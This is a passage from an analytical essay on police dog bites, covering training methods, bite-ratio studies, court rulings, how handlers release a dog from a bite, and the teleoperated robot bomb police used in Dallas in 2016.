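In both cases, the dog did what the handler wanted. The experts the Forum consulted thought that handlers usually cause the mistakes in canine units. Donald Cook, a lawyer who sues police over dog bites, agrees on this point and calls the bites "a cop problem". Even people who were present can disagree about whether someone was surrendering. In Salt Lake City, an officer charged with assault over a 2020 dog attack testified that the suspect was uncooperative and about to flee, while the suspect testified that he was complying. Police Magazine reports that the jury acquitted the officer.

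### Bite and hold or find and bark

The main alternative to bite and hold is "find and bark", also called "bark and hold". The dog barks at a person who keeps still and should bite only if the person flees or attacks. The US Department of Justice recommended it in 2001, and the Stanford centre's model policy requires it, but few American forces use it. Participants at the Forum's meeting objected that it "moves the decision-making from the handler to the canine". The canine association makes the same argument and adds that a handler can recall a bite-and-hold dog by voice at any point.

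This argument is fairly good when the handler can see the suspect, because she has picked the man herself and can call the dog back if he gives up. It seems much weaker in a dark warehouse, where neither kind of training lets her decide at the moment of the bite. A bite-and-hold dog bites everyone it finds, while a find-and-bark dog bites those who move. The find-and-bark dog adds a condition to the permission the handler has already given, so it's hard to see what decision she has lost. If the cleaner stands still, the handler also gains time to arrive and look at him.

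Movement is a poor sign of danger. The girl in Calgary ran because a dog was there. Bob Eden, a police dog trainer who prefers bite and hold, warns that a find-and-bark dog is likely to bite a suspect who merely stumbles. Some dogs come to treat the bite as their reward, and bump the suspect to make him move. An armed man can also lie still. The canine association's brief describes one who hid under leaves, sat up as a dog named Pepper approached, and shot it dead. The two methods may also differ less in practice than on paper. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Finds Mixed Results in Curbing Police Dog Bites* reports a Los Angeles sheriff's sergeant's view that dogs will bite a suspect who moves under either policy.

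### What the bite rates show

Researchers and police usually use a bite ratio to measure force by dogs. This is the number of apprehensions with a bite divided by the number of all apprehensions in which a dog took part.

*Deployment of Violence* (Campbell, Berk and Fyfe, 1998) examined the Los Angeles police from June 1990 to July 1992 and repeated the analysis for the county sheriff's department. The data came mainly from dog handlers' reports. The police dogs bit 44% of the suspects they helped to catch, and the sheriff's dogs bit 36%. The odds of a bite were seven times as high when a suspect ignored a warning and 14 times as high when a suspect refused to leave a hiding place. Some of these figures depend on handlers' own accounts of what suspects did, and results for individual encounters changed when the analysis included officers' unverifiable claims about provocation.

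They also found that police used dogs disproportionately in areas with more minority residents, even when the analysis controlled for the factors that police claimed determined where dogs went. Among suspects whom dogs had helped to catch, however, Black suspects were less likely than white suspects to have been bitten. Both findings can be true because the first depends on where commanders send dogs and the second on what happens once a dog is there. Commanders therefore help decide whom dogs bite, although they may never meet the suspect.

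The Los Angeles police then moved to find and bark under a chief who arrived in 1992, and the *Los Angeles Times* reports that the share of suspects bitten fell from one in four to under one in ten. The one-in-four figure is doubtful, because the newspaper's own totals for the late 1980s, over 300 bites a year and about 650 arrests in 1989, imply nearly half. Still, bites fell from a few hundred a year to a few dozen, a drop too large for any plausible counting error to explain.

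It is much less clear whether the new training caused the fall. Bites had already been dropping for more than a year. Over the same period, the department also moved some handlers out, took dogs away from others, wrote its first manual and began routine warnings in two languages. Some officers credited frightening publicity, which led more suspects to give up. The sheriff's department, which kept find and bite, had a ratio of about 24% after 1992 and argued that the police were lowering theirs by sending dogs after car thieves who surrendered easily. Sending dogs on such searches can lower the ratio without reducing the number of people bitten. A unit that finds 40 robbers and bites 10 has a ratio of 25%, but if it also finds 60 car thieves who all give up, its ratio falls to 10%.

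The best-known direct comparison of the two methods suggests the opposite. For *Barks or Bites?*, Mesloh (2006) sent a survey to all 334 registered police dog handlers in Florida. The 181 who replied reported their own apprehensions and bites.

| Force or group | Bite ratio | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police, 1990–1992 | 44% | Mainly handlers' reports |
| Los Angeles sheriff, 1989–1991 | 36% | Mainly handlers' reports |
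| Los Angeles police, after the change | Under 10% | Press account |
| Florida, 46 bark-and-hold dogs | 22.4% (mean) | Handlers' survey answers |
| Florida, 135 bite-and-hold dogs | 15.7% (mean) | Handlers' survey answers |

Mesloh's data are too weak to support his conclusion that a general move to find and bark would be unwarranted and potentially damaging. In his regression, which adjusts for breed and training, the estimated effect of the method is only about twice its standard error. This is barely significant at the usual 5% level, although his table marks it as significant at 1%. He also didn't know how long each dog had trained in its method, so some of the barking dogs may have been habitual biters whose handlers retrained them after complaints.

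Mesloh thought it more likely that handlers with find-and-bark dogs may send them into more situations because they trust the dogs to judge correctly. If so, the extra bites come from handlers relying on the dog to make the decision, and a force could counter that by keeping its rules on release as strict as before. Mesloh's other results suggest that training method isn't the largest factor. Belgian Malinois had about twice the bite ratio of German shepherds. Dogs with a background in Schutzhund, a sport in which they work off the lead under voice control, had lower ratios.

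Wasilczuk (2023), in *The Racialized Violence of Police Canine Force*, cites a study of American emergency departments that found 32,951 police dog bites from 2005 to 2013. In one Maryland county, only about a third of people with such bites had gone to an emergency department. If that held nationally, the total would be about 93,000, or 10,400 a year. *A One Health Approach to Public Safety*, a review of police dogs in the United States, reports published bite ratios of 14% to 44% and finds little recent data. Ratios can also rise again. In 2013, Public Radio East's *In Los Angeles County, It's Bark and Hold vs. Find and Bite* reported that monitors of the Los Angeles sheriff's department had found that the share of its dogs' apprehensions that involved a bite had trebled in recent years.

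### Bites that no one ordered

None of these ratios separates the bites that handlers intended from those they didn't. Police Magazine advises forces to record unintended bites, but nobody seems to publish a national count, so the evidence is mostly reports of individual incidents.

Police dogs sometimes bite police officers. In Fremont, California, a dog bit a sergeant who was trying to catch a suspect. The sergeant's gun went off and wounded the suspect, according to the preliminary police account in CBS News' *Police sergeant shot Fremont robbery suspect by mistake*. Police Magazine found that most accidental bites of officers in Prince George's County happened on patrol and only a few in training classes. Dogs belonging to eight handlers there bit 60 civilians in 11 months of 1998, and court records and interviews indicated that officers sometimes let dogs attack whomever they met.

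Movement is again the best-documented trigger. The Washington checklist tells officers around a search area to stand still if they meet a dog team, because running may cause the dog to fix on them. This is good advice for officers who have been briefed, but a child or a cleaner won't have heard it, and it is natural to run from a large dog.

Injuries from military dogs are better documented than their causes. Health.mil's *Incidence of Dog Bites Among Military Working Dog Handlers, 2012–2023* (2024) reports 422.9 bites per 10,000 person-years among American handlers, compared with 22.5 among military police. Handlers spend their working lives with dogs, and the figures don't show which dogs bit them or whether anyone had given a command. The figures therefore establish that the work is hazardous to handlers, but don't show whether military dogs often choose the wrong target.

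### How much the handler influences the dog

An experiment with detection dogs suggests that the handler's judgment of the threat and the dog's judgment of where a person is may be less separate than they have seemed so far. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested 18 teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched twice under each of four conditions. None of the search areas contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. In one condition, the researchers told handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. In another, they hid food or toys to attract the dog. A third condition combined the paper with the decoy, and the fourth used neither.

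The handlers reported 225 alerts. In areas with a paper marker, they reported more alerts at the marker than elsewhere, and the markers influenced the location of alerts more than the decoys did. The handler's beliefs therefore affected what the team found.

The experiment can't show whether the dogs were responding to cues from their handlers. A handler might have slowed down or stared at the paper and the dog might have responded, or the dog might have done nothing special and the handler might have called an alert because she expected one. Because there was no real target, the experiment also didn't measure how well dogs find one, or whether a strong scent would outweigh a handler's expectation.

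The result applies less directly to patrol dogs, since a bite is harder to imagine than an alert. It is most relevant before the bite. If a handler is convinced that the robber is behind a certain door and the dog shows interest there, she shouldn't treat that interest as fully independent confirmation. Even if it were, it would confirm only that somebody is behind the door, not that the person is the robber.

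### Whose decision the courts examine

American constitutional law deals with this division by asking whether the officer acted reasonably, not whether the dog did. Under the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*, force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. *Police service dogs use force continuum* applies the Court's three factors to dogs: how serious the crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he is actively trying to evade arrest. A handler can answer these questions about the armed robber, but not about a cleaner she doesn't know is there.

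*Graham* governs force used in a seizure, and *Brower v. County of Inyo*, decided the same year, limits what counts as a seizure. Police had blocked a road with a truck, and a man in a stolen car crashed into it and died. The Court held that a seizure requires officers to stop someone by means they have intentionally applied, and that the roadblock met this test. There is no seizure if a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall. A deliberate stop is still a seizure when officers stop the wrong person.

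A bite by a loose dog can resemble either the roadblock or the runaway car. In *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), a police dog searching a house for a burglar bit a woman who had been asleep there. A federal appeals court treated the bite as a seizure because the officer had sent the dog to find and bite whoever was inside. In *Dunigan v. Noble* (2004), another appeals court found no seizure when a dog bit a woman in her home during her son's arrest, because nothing showed that the officer had meant the dog to bite her. On this reasoning, the cleaner in the warehouse could probably have a court decide whether the force was reasonable. A child attacked by a dog that had lost its suspect, as in Calgary, might instead have to rely on state law or on a constitutional due process claim, which generally requires conduct that "shocks the conscience".

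Someone bitten by a police dog can get as far as the reasonableness test and still lose. Sara Lowry was asleep in her office in San Diego when police responded to a burglar alarm at night. They called out, got no answer and released a dog, which bit through her lip. In 2016, a panel of appeal judges called the use of a dog "severe" force and refused to assume that anyone inside a building after an alarm is an immediate threat. A larger panel of the same court reversed this in 2017, called the force "moderate" and ruled for the city. Lowry's case is about as close as a real one comes to that of the cleaner in the warehouse, and the handler's decision to release the dog was lawful although it led to an innocent woman's injury.

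### Weapon or search tool

The choice between "severe" and "moderate" mattered because more serious force needs a stronger justification. In the Lowry case, the canine association argued that a dog is a tool for finding people, not a weapon. An earlier appeals decision, *Robinette v. Barnes* (1988), had held that a police dog is not a deadly weapon. Deaths from police dogs are rare, but Salt Lake County's district attorney argued that dogs used to catch suspects are likely enough to cause serious injury that their bites should go through the review process for deadly force (Salt Lake Tribune, 2020). Wasilczuk would class both the bites and the unleashed dogs as deadly force.

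The police have a strong case for using dogs to search. The canine association cites a test in East Lansing in which dog teams located hidden people with 93% accuracy and officers with 59%. One dog cleared a building in 84 seconds, while up to four officers took almost 21 minutes. The association took these figures from the website of Adlerhorst, a kennel that sells police dogs. An independent repeat would be useful, but a large advantage for the dog is easy to believe. Dogs also let officers stay back from someone who may be armed. A study in Montgomery County, Maryland, summarised by Mesloh, found that handlers were less likely than other officers to be injured while catching a suspect.

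Most of this supports using dogs to find people but has little bearing on the bite. In 1989, ordinary Los Angeles patrol officers sent about 70 people to hospital in 300,000 arrests, while the 15 or 16 dog handlers sent 100 in about 650 arrests. Handlers deal with more people who hide, but the gap is very large. A bite may still protect officers by disabling a suspect before he can shoot, though this benefit is the hardest to measure. According to Undark (2023), 91% of 255 surveyed officers called dogs important or very important for their protection, yet no published field data appear to show that dogs make officers safer.

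Salt Lake City stopped using dogs to apprehend people but kept them for searching and tracking. *De-fanged* (Adams, Mourtgos and colleagues, 2023) compared felony arrests before and after the change and found no statistical increase in resistance or in injuries to officers or suspects. This is evidence against the claim that officers would often be injured without dogs that bite, but one city's figures can't rule out a small or rare benefit, such as one shooting prevented in several years.

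Prison officials claim a different benefit, deterrence. Virginia's corrections department, VADOC (2025), reports that dogs were present at 40 incidents in February 2025 and that staff used them in 3 of those. In July, dogs were present at 56 incidents and staff used them in 1. The department credits the dogs with deterring violence in all the others, but does not compare these incidents with ones where no dog was present.

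The Stanford centre's policy separates the two uses. When a dog is used only to search for someone, the handler must prevent contact and decide with that in mind whether to keep the dog on a lead. In the warehouse, a dog on a long line could lead the handler to the cleaner without biting him, and she would see who was there before judging the threat. If she found the robber instead, she would be within range of his gun when she made that judgement.

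## Does a dog let go when it is told to?

If the dog in the warehouse bites the cleaner, the handler's first way to stop it is the verbal release, a command such as "out" that orders the dog to let go. Some American handlers give it in Dutch ("los") or Spanish ("suelta"). Trainers generally agree that a police dog should know the command but disagree about how far handlers should rely on it in a real arrest. Nobody keeps a national count of how often dogs ignore it.

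### How a dog learns to let go

Police1's *Tactical advantages of a K-9 verbal release* describes training that begins with a tug toy. The trainer plays tug with an untrained dog, then stops pulling and gives the command to let go. A still toy is less exciting, so the dog soon opens its mouth, and the trainer immediately restarts the game. Over many repetitions, the trainer plays more and more roughly, and jerks the lead if the dog doesn't respond.

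Then two helpers in padded suits take the place of the toy. The dog wears a muzzle at first, so the handler can pull it back if it ignores her. Police1's trainer often uses "heel" as the release command, because a dog can't walk at its handler's side and bite someone at the same time. Once the dog obeys reliably, the muzzle comes off. The dog bites one helper, lets go on command, and immediately gets to bite the other. The fights get longer, and the helpers move about, yell and fire blanks. In this trainer's experience, a dog that lets go after 20 to 30 seconds of fighting will most likely let go after a fight of any length.

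A real bite is harder to stop than one in training. In training, a dog that lets go is rewarded with another bite, but on the street letting go usually ends the fight, so the dog probably has less reason to obey. The person being bitten is also in pain. Ann Schiavone, a professor of animal law, says in The Marshall Project's *When Police Violence Is a Dog Bite* (2020) that people find it very hard to keep still when a dog bites them, and that moving leads to more biting. A training helper can go limp to calm the dog, but an untrained person would find that hard to do.

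Breeders have also selected police dogs for toughness, and Police1's trainer thinks many will sometimes put up with any correction rather than let go. Some dogs have learned that punishment follows the release command, and a few bite harder as soon as they hear the words that usually come before the command, such as "Show me your hands". An officer who shouts this at a suspect may therefore make the bite worse.

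### Calling the dog back before it bites

A recall orders the dog to return before it reaches anyone, so it can prevent injury altogether. *SWAT Dog Training Manual* (Nope, 2011), which sets standards for experienced police dogs in Utah, treats recall as one of the main ways to control a dog that has picked the wrong target. A related command, "disengage", ends the dog's task whether it is still running or already biting. The manual's reasons for using it include a wrong target and a suspect who is too panicked to obey orders but threatens nobody.

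To use either command in time, the handler has to see the mistake in the few seconds before contact, which the Calgary handler couldn't do and the warehouse handler probably can't. Even if the handler sees it, the dog may not obey. Bourne's *Disobedient*, an investigation by the Florida television team 10 Investigates, describes a teenager in Roswell who sat down on a kerb in 2016 and put his hands up, then down. The handler shouted "Stop! Off!" but the dog bit the teenager, and the handler's report said that the dog had interpreted the movements as "furtive". In 2018 a dog named Drogo ran at a woman walking her husky, although his handler had called "No, Down, Here". Nobody seems to have published how often police dogs obey a recall in the field.

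### Taking the dog off by hand

If the command fails, the handler can use her hands. In a lift-off, she holds the dog up by the collar, which restricts its breathing until it lets go. She can also push a breaker bar, or break stick, into the dog's mouth. Leerburg's *The K-9 Tactical Release* describes a third method, which makes the dog gag. The handler slides a chain collar high up the dog's throat, grips it tightly and pushes the dog in and upwards, towards the person it is biting. Many dogs let go before they gag, and the release takes a few seconds if the handler does it properly.

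For emergencies, such as when the person looks unconscious or the dog has bitten an officer, Nope describes three rougher holds: squeezing the dog's head between two rigid hands, an ordinary choke-hold, and tightening a chain collar until it cuts off the dog's air. After each one, the handler has to keep hold of the head in case the dog bites again.

Nope classes the lift-off as a training exercise in which the handler lifts the dog while ordering it to bite, so that it learns to hold on until it runs out of air. A handler who later lifts the same dog to get it off someone is therefore doing what the dog has practised resisting. But Police1's trainer uses the lift-off as a calm fallback when a normally obedient dog ignores both the command and a correction, and finds that most dogs then let go on the next bite.

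All these methods require the handler to be within arm's reach, and they can add to the injury. *We Spent a Year Investigating Police Dogs. Here Are Six Takeaways* (The Marshall Project, 2020) reports that, according to some experts, pulling a dog off tears flesh.

### What the tests require

Utah's standards list release on command, disengagement, an "over-ride command", a tactical release and an emergency release among the critical behaviours for these dogs. The over-ride command makes the dog bite a passive person it has found and is holding in place without touching. It is for when the handler notices a slow, furtive movement that the dog wouldn't recognise as dangerous.

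For a verbal release, the dog must let go immediately, stay quiet, and not bite again just because the person coughs or cries out. In Utah's tactical release, the handler takes control of the dog's head before giving the command, and the dog has three seconds to obey. Leerburg also uses the term for the collar gag, which relies mainly on a reflex, so a report of a "tactical release" doesn't show whether the dog obeyed a command.

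| Standard | Time allowed | Commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, verbal release | Immediate | Normally one |
| Utah, tactical release | 3 seconds | Normally one, with hands on the dog |
| Florida, state certification | None given | Up to four |
| National Police Canine Association | 45 seconds | Up to four |

The last two standards come from Bourne, who also reports that some states have none. Allowing four commands makes a test much easier. A dog that obeys a command half the time would pass about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$) if its response to each command were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a dog that has just ignored one command is likely to ignore the next, but passing is still weak evidence that a dog obeys the first command.

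Utah's tests try to imitate real deployments. The dog must not know the people who play suspects. In one scenario it sits through gunfire, a brawl and a screeching car before it chases and bites a man. The handler then orders it to disengage, and it has to stay disengaged while the man keeps shouting and flailing in fear. But the man is acting, and the handler knows the test is coming. None of the eleven scenarios has the handler call the dog back before it reaches someone, though an experienced dog has presumably passed a recall test elsewhere. Charlie Mesloh, whose Florida survey compared barking and biting dogs, told Bourne that certification has "virtually nothing to do with a real-life deployment", and that the same is true of officers' shooting tests.

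### What a test can prove

Suppose a dog lets go on command in ten trials out of ten. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

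A dog that lets go on command in all ten trials might still ignore the command in about a quarter of its bites. It may well be far more reliable than that, but ten trials are too few to tell.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Seven of Utah's eleven scenarios require the dog to let go or disengage, so a dog that passes the full set once belongs in the second row. A handler can also certify a dog in a single scenario, which puts the dog in the first row at best. Judges may allow retakes, which weaken the evidence further because a dog that fails half the time has a 75% chance of passing if it gets a second try.

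The uncertainty is large across a whole police force. The Marshall Project reported more than 220 police dog bites in Indianapolis from 2017 to 2019. If the dogs failed to let go 1% of the time, there would have been about 2 failures over those three years, compared with about 57 if they failed 26% of the time. A perfect score out of ten for each dog would not reliably distinguish between these two rates.

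The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because ten releases from the same helper in one afternoon aren't really independent. Even 299 releases from a padded suit would establish the failure rate only for padded suits.

Better figures shouldn't be hard to collect. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *National Canine (K9) Unit Manual* (2015) requires dogs that both patrol and detect to train for at least eight hours each pay period, and handlers to keep a log. Teams must also recertify every year, and a handler whose team fails can't use the dog for police work until the team passes. If handlers also logged whether the dog let go on the first command, and after how many seconds, they would probably reach 299 trials within a year or two. Police could use body-camera video to measure the same two things in real bites.

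### What happens in the field

Bourne's team reviewed dozens of bites and picked out 16 as the clearest examples of dogs disobeying their handlers. These bites took place in 14 cities from 2015 to 2021. Three happened within minutes of each other in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2017, when police sent a dog named Ronin after a man they suspected of stealing an SUV. Ronin bit two officers before he reached the suspect.

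| Bite | What the handler did | Time to release |
|---|---|---|
| Huntsville, first officer | Repeated commands, then choked the dog | 40 seconds |
| Huntsville, second officer | Repeated commands, then choked the dog | 30 seconds |
| Huntsville, suspect | Commands, pulled the collar | About 20 seconds |
| Roswell, teenager | Commands, tried to choke the dog, raised the power of a shock collar | 40 seconds, then a second bite of 8 |
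| St. Paul, woman taking out her rubbish | Commands, then choked the dog | 30 seconds |
| Lake Charles, car passenger | Nine commands, pulled the choke chain, hit the dog twice | 50 seconds |

In every one of these cases the handler had to use force on the dog. Yet in every case but the last, the first bite ended within the 45 seconds that the National Police Canine Association allows in its test, which suggests that the limit is far too long. The Lake Charles handler later asked the woman's lawyer whether he knew of any dog that would let go in such a chaotic scene. If no dog would, that is a reason to send fewer dogs into such scenes.

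These cases don't give a failure rate, because Bourne's team went looking for failures. Failures should be compared with bites, since a dog that hasn't bitten anyone can't refuse to let go. Don Slavik, who runs the United States Police Canine Association, instead pointed to the tens of thousands of deployments a year in which nothing like this happens, but most deployments don't end in a bite. If American emergency departments went on treating police dog bites at their 2005–2013 rate, 16 failures in seven years would be fewer than one per thousand such visits. That count leaves out any failures that nobody filmed or reported, so the true rate could be many times higher.

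At least six of the 14 dogs stayed in service. St. Paul, which was more responsive than most, retired its dog, moved the handler out of the unit and changed its policies.

The Marshall Project and three partners examined more than 150 serious cases of police dog bites for a 2020 investigation. Trainers and handlers told the reporters that a bite should last seconds, but some dogs take far longer to let go. In 2018, police in Montgomery, Alabama, sent a dog into a dark, nearly empty house after a burglary call, and it bit Joseph Pettaway. His family says he was repairing the house and had permission to sleep there. The Marshall Project reports that the handler took almost two minutes to pull the dog off. The dog had torn an artery in Pettaway's groin, and he bled to death.

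A dog may also fail to let go because nobody present knows the release command. In one case listed by The Marshall Project (2020), a police dog held a veterinary technician in Georgia for at least two minutes for this reason. An unusual command word may prevent a suspect from calling the dog off, but it also prevents anyone else who doesn't know the word from doing so. If the handler is hurt or out of earshot, her colleagues may have to work out how to pull the dog off by hand.

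### When the handler waits

A long bite on video doesn't by itself show that a dog disobeyed, because the handler may have been slow to give the command to let go. Bourne's figures are mostly about the time from that command to the release. In American excessive-force cases, the time from the person's surrender to the command often matters more.

The Ninth Circuit case *Rosenbaum v. City of San Jose* (2024) arose from an arrest in 2019. San Jose police went to arrest Zachary Rosenbaum at his partner's home after a domestic violence report. He stood at the top of the stairs and argued for about six minutes, and the officers warned him that they would send a dog. The handler then sent the dog, Kurt. When the officers reached Rosenbaum, he was sitting against a wall, unarmed, with Kurt biting his forearm. Kurt dragged him onto his stomach, and the handler said "good boy". One officer stood on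 Rosenbaum's legs, another put a foot on his shoulder, and at least one pointed a gun at him. By Rosenbaum's account, which the video generally supports, Kurt kept biting him for more than 20 seconds after he had surrendered and lain flat. The handler told Kurt to let go about 43 seconds after sending him.

The handler, Officer Dunn, and the other officers asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The appeals court refused, holding that officers break clearly established law if they let a dog keep biting someone who has fully surrendered and is under their control. The court did not find that these officers had done so. It had to view the disputed facts in Rosenbaum's favour at that stage, and it left a jury to decide whether the force was reasonable. It also did not consider whether the officers should have sent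 the dog at all.

The court compared two of its older cases, which show that the length of a bite matters little on its own. In *Watkins v. City of Oakland* (1998), police answering a silent alarm sent a dog into a commercial warehouse, where it found a man hiding under a car. By his account, the officer arrived and ordered him to show his hands but didn't call the dog off. He couldn't comply because he was recoiling from the bite, and the dog kept biting him for another 10 to 30 seconds. The court refused that officer immunity too. In *Miller v. Clark County* (2003), a deputy heard a man scream in dark woods and needed 45 to 60 seconds to reach him. That bite was longer, but the deputy ordered the dog to let go as soon as he saw that the man was unarmed, and the dog promptly did. The court found no excessive force.

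The handler who finds her dog biting the cleaner is in much the same position as the officer in *Watkins*. If she waits for the cleaner to show both hands before she calls the dog off, the bite may prevent him from doing so.

Courthouse News reports a similar ruling in the case of Talmika Bates, whom a Brentwood police dog held by the scalp for about a minute. The judge said that leaving the dog on her head for 40 seconds after she had surrendered aloud was a "serious intrusion", and that a bite can last unlawfully long even if the officer was right to order it.

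These rulings also affect officers who don't handle the dog. Kurt's handler testified that nobody else at the scene was trained to handle the dog, yet the trial court held that a jury could find the sergeant and three other officers liable as "integral participants". The officers didn't challenge this on appeal, so the appeals court didn't address it, although OC Sheriff's *Constitutional Policing Update* (2024), a bulletin for deputies in Orange County, California, reports it as part of that court's decision. The bulletin may still do some good if it leads deputies to tell a slow handler to call off the dog.

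In some cases, both the handler and the dog are at fault. In Talladega, Alabama, in 2015, Ashley White asked a handler to get his dog off her, and Bourne reports that he told her to wait. After officers had handcuffed her, he pulled the dog's collar and repeated "los", the order to let go. The dog let go, then bit her hand. The handler gave the order late and the dog didn't listen, so correcting only one of them would not have been enough.

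### Voice or hands?

Police1's trainer has met many handlers who don't mind that their dogs won't release on command, because they would "never do that on the street". They would leave the dog biting to distract the suspect while they approach, and until someone has handcuffed him. He considers this a serious tactical mistake, because officers who have to walk up and take hold of the dog lose the distance it gave them. In a junkyard exercise, he first let a team approach a hidden man and lift the dog off him. Then he had them stay behind cover, call the dog back and order the man out into the open. The team preferred the second way, and the handler later used it in a real arrest.

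There is also a legal argument for releasing the dog by voice. Kevin Sheldahl, a retired deputy who trains police dog teams, argues that force must end as soon as an officer can tell that the suspect is complying, and that a general appeal to "officer safety" won't persuade a court to excuse a longer bite. In *Use of Force with a Patrol K-9*, he accepts physical release when the arrest team has good reason to take hold of the suspect, but attacks trainers who teach it as the only method. If the handler can't call the dog off by voice, the bite continues until she reaches the dog. In the Miller case that would have taken up to a minute, even if the deputy had known at once that the man was harmless.

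Barrett (2026), an expert witness who defends handlers in court, writes in *Make me Understand* that he is seeing more cases in which handlers used the breaker bar. Plaintiffs' lawyers and experts object that the bite continues while the handler works the bar in, that needing the bar shows a lack of verbal control, and that the bar makes the dog bite harder and shake its head. Barrett replies that a handler who is holding the collar can prevent a second bite by a dog that is still highly aroused.

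Second bites do happen. The dogs in Roswell and Talladega let go and bit again, and one in Largo, Florida, bit a compliant driver on the head, then the leg, then the shoe. But Barrett's post is largely advice on how to justify the bar in a police report, and he gives no figures on whether it prevents more harm than it causes. His argument also supports only holding the collar, which a handler can do while giving a verbal command, as in Utah's tactical release. Combining the two seems better than either method alone when the handler is already beside the dog, but from across the warehouse she needs a dog that obeys her voice.

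### Commands at a distance

An officer can sometimes start a bite from a distance just by opening a vehicle door remotely. Fish & Wildlife requires a "bailout system" in patrol dogs' vehicles so that an officer in trouble can summon the dog. In 2006, a San Diego County deputy struggling with a shoplifting suspect, Deborah Hooper, pressed a button on his belt that released his German shepherd, and the dog tore off large pieces of her scalp. There is no button that makes a dog let go, so a remote order to stop works only if the dog obeys it.

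A handler can give commands from a distance through a radio speaker on the dog's harness. This would help if the dog can't otherwise hear her, but nobody seems to have published how often it gets a dog to release a bite. A dog that ignores a handler standing over it seems unlikely to obey the same command from a speaker.

Tones and vibrations have been tested more thoroughly, but only for steering. In *A Maximum Effort Control System*, a 2010 Auburn University dissertation, Miller fitted a dog with a satellite receiver, motion sensors and a small computer that guided it by tones and vibrations, without a handler directing each turn. The dog reached its destination in 86.6% of trials overall, with 97.7% success on courses with two waypoints but only 70.1% on those with three. Scientific American's *Fido Learns To Fetch From Afar* reported the figure of nearly 98% and correctly noted that it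 was for two-waypoint courses.

The drop is larger than one more waypoint should cause. If each waypoint had carried the same independent risk, the two-waypoint result would predict about 97% success with three, so something else about the longer courses must have been harder for the dog or the computer. The system also has to track the dog's position. After 10 seconds of simulated satellite loss, its estimate was off by 7.5 metres on average, which could place the dog in the wrong room of a building. Turning left at a tone on a practice course also doesn't show that a dog would let go of someone's arm when it hears a tone.

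Electric collars are the only remote device that handlers in these cases tried during real bites, and in the two cases Bourne describes, they didn't end the bite promptly. In Roswell, the dog held on for 40 seconds while the handler raised the power. In Sonoma County in 2020, a deputy heard the handler give the release command six times, and the handler reported that the collar may have been malfunctioning. Police1's trainer uses the collars in training to enforce a command the dog already knows. But they work through discomfort or pain, and Utah's standards require a police dog to show "considerable pain tolerance", which judges test by intimidating it and physically stinging it. The dogs that score best may need the strongest shocks, which would make the collar less reliable and harder to defend on welfare grounds. An electric collar can also interfere with the physical back-up, because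 Leerburg's collar gag only works if the chain collar sits higher on the neck than any other.

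## Who decides when a police or security robot uses force?

A teleoperated robot does no harm until its operator triggers it, and she can change her mind up to that moment. A dog that has bitten someone, by contrast, holds on until something makes it let go. American police are known to have killed someone with a robot only once, in Dallas in July 2016. People made every decision in that case, but outsiders later had trouble checking some of them.

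### Dallas, July 2016

Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a peaceful protest. He killed five officers and retreated to the second floor of El Centro College. The fullest accounts come from WFAA, a Dallas television station that interviewed officers and obtained their body-camera video, and from Thompson's *Standoff* (2020).

The SWAT team had Johnson trapped in an alcove, but his rifle rounds went through the plasterboard walls, and the officers could see only a small part of the hallway he might charge down. He said he had planted bombs. The police negotiator said he talked to Johnson for four hours, but the police chief, David Brown, said it was two.

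Thompson describes the options the team considered. Tear gas might have brought Johnson out shooting, and many officers didn't have their masks. Firing heavy rifles through the wall would have meant guessing where he was, in a building that might still have held students. One police robot had an arm that could hold a shotgun, but it moved so slowly that Johnson would probably have shot it first. Jeremy Borchardt, the team's explosives specialist, proposed putting a pound of C-4 on a robot, because the robot would only have to get close to Johnson.

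His sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first. The team normally used a few grams of explosive at a time. The blast would bounce off the walls and might injure officers, but if they pulled back far enough to be safe, Johnson might escape. Borchardt replied that their orders already authorised deadly force and didn't limit it to bullets. Hertel then agreed, and Brown approved the plan. According to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*, Brown asked how much explosive they were using and told them only not to bring the building down.

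Brown said his officers had improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* partly supports him, since the force's training records contain no hint of such a use. But the idea was less new than it sounds, since Borchardt had, according to Thompson, already been using a borrowed robot to place small charges on doors.

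Borchardt drove the robot down the hall by remote control. On its camera he saw Johnson crouch with his rifle up, then almost lie down in front of the machine. Police had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice, and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed a backup detonator and the bomb went off.

CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) instead reports the chief saying that the robot was behind a brick wall, with Johnson on the other side. The difference matters because an operator who can't see past a wall can't check whether the suspect has just put down his gun. Borchardt was steering the robot, so his account is probably more accurate.

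The officers in the hallway judged the threat, which was easy by police standards because the man had killed five of their colleagues and was still shooting. Brown authorised the charge, and Borchardt and his colleague set it off. People made every decision, including the robot's route. An article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, argues that legal responsibility was therefore the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself. This seems right, and it is the main advantage of teleoperation over a robot that picks its own target.

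Knowing who decided to use force doesn't show that they decided well. A grand jury declined to charge the Dallas officers, but KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the authorities had withheld the transcripts of the negotiations. WFAA requested the full investigation in October 2018, and city officials resisted for years. The public therefore had little evidence about the judgement that most needed checking, which was that talking had failed and waiting was too dangerous.

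Police want robots at standoffs partly to deliver things like food without risking an officer. The story about the phone could also make that harder, because the next armed man who hears that a robot is bringing him a phone has some reason to shoot at it.

### Working from a distance

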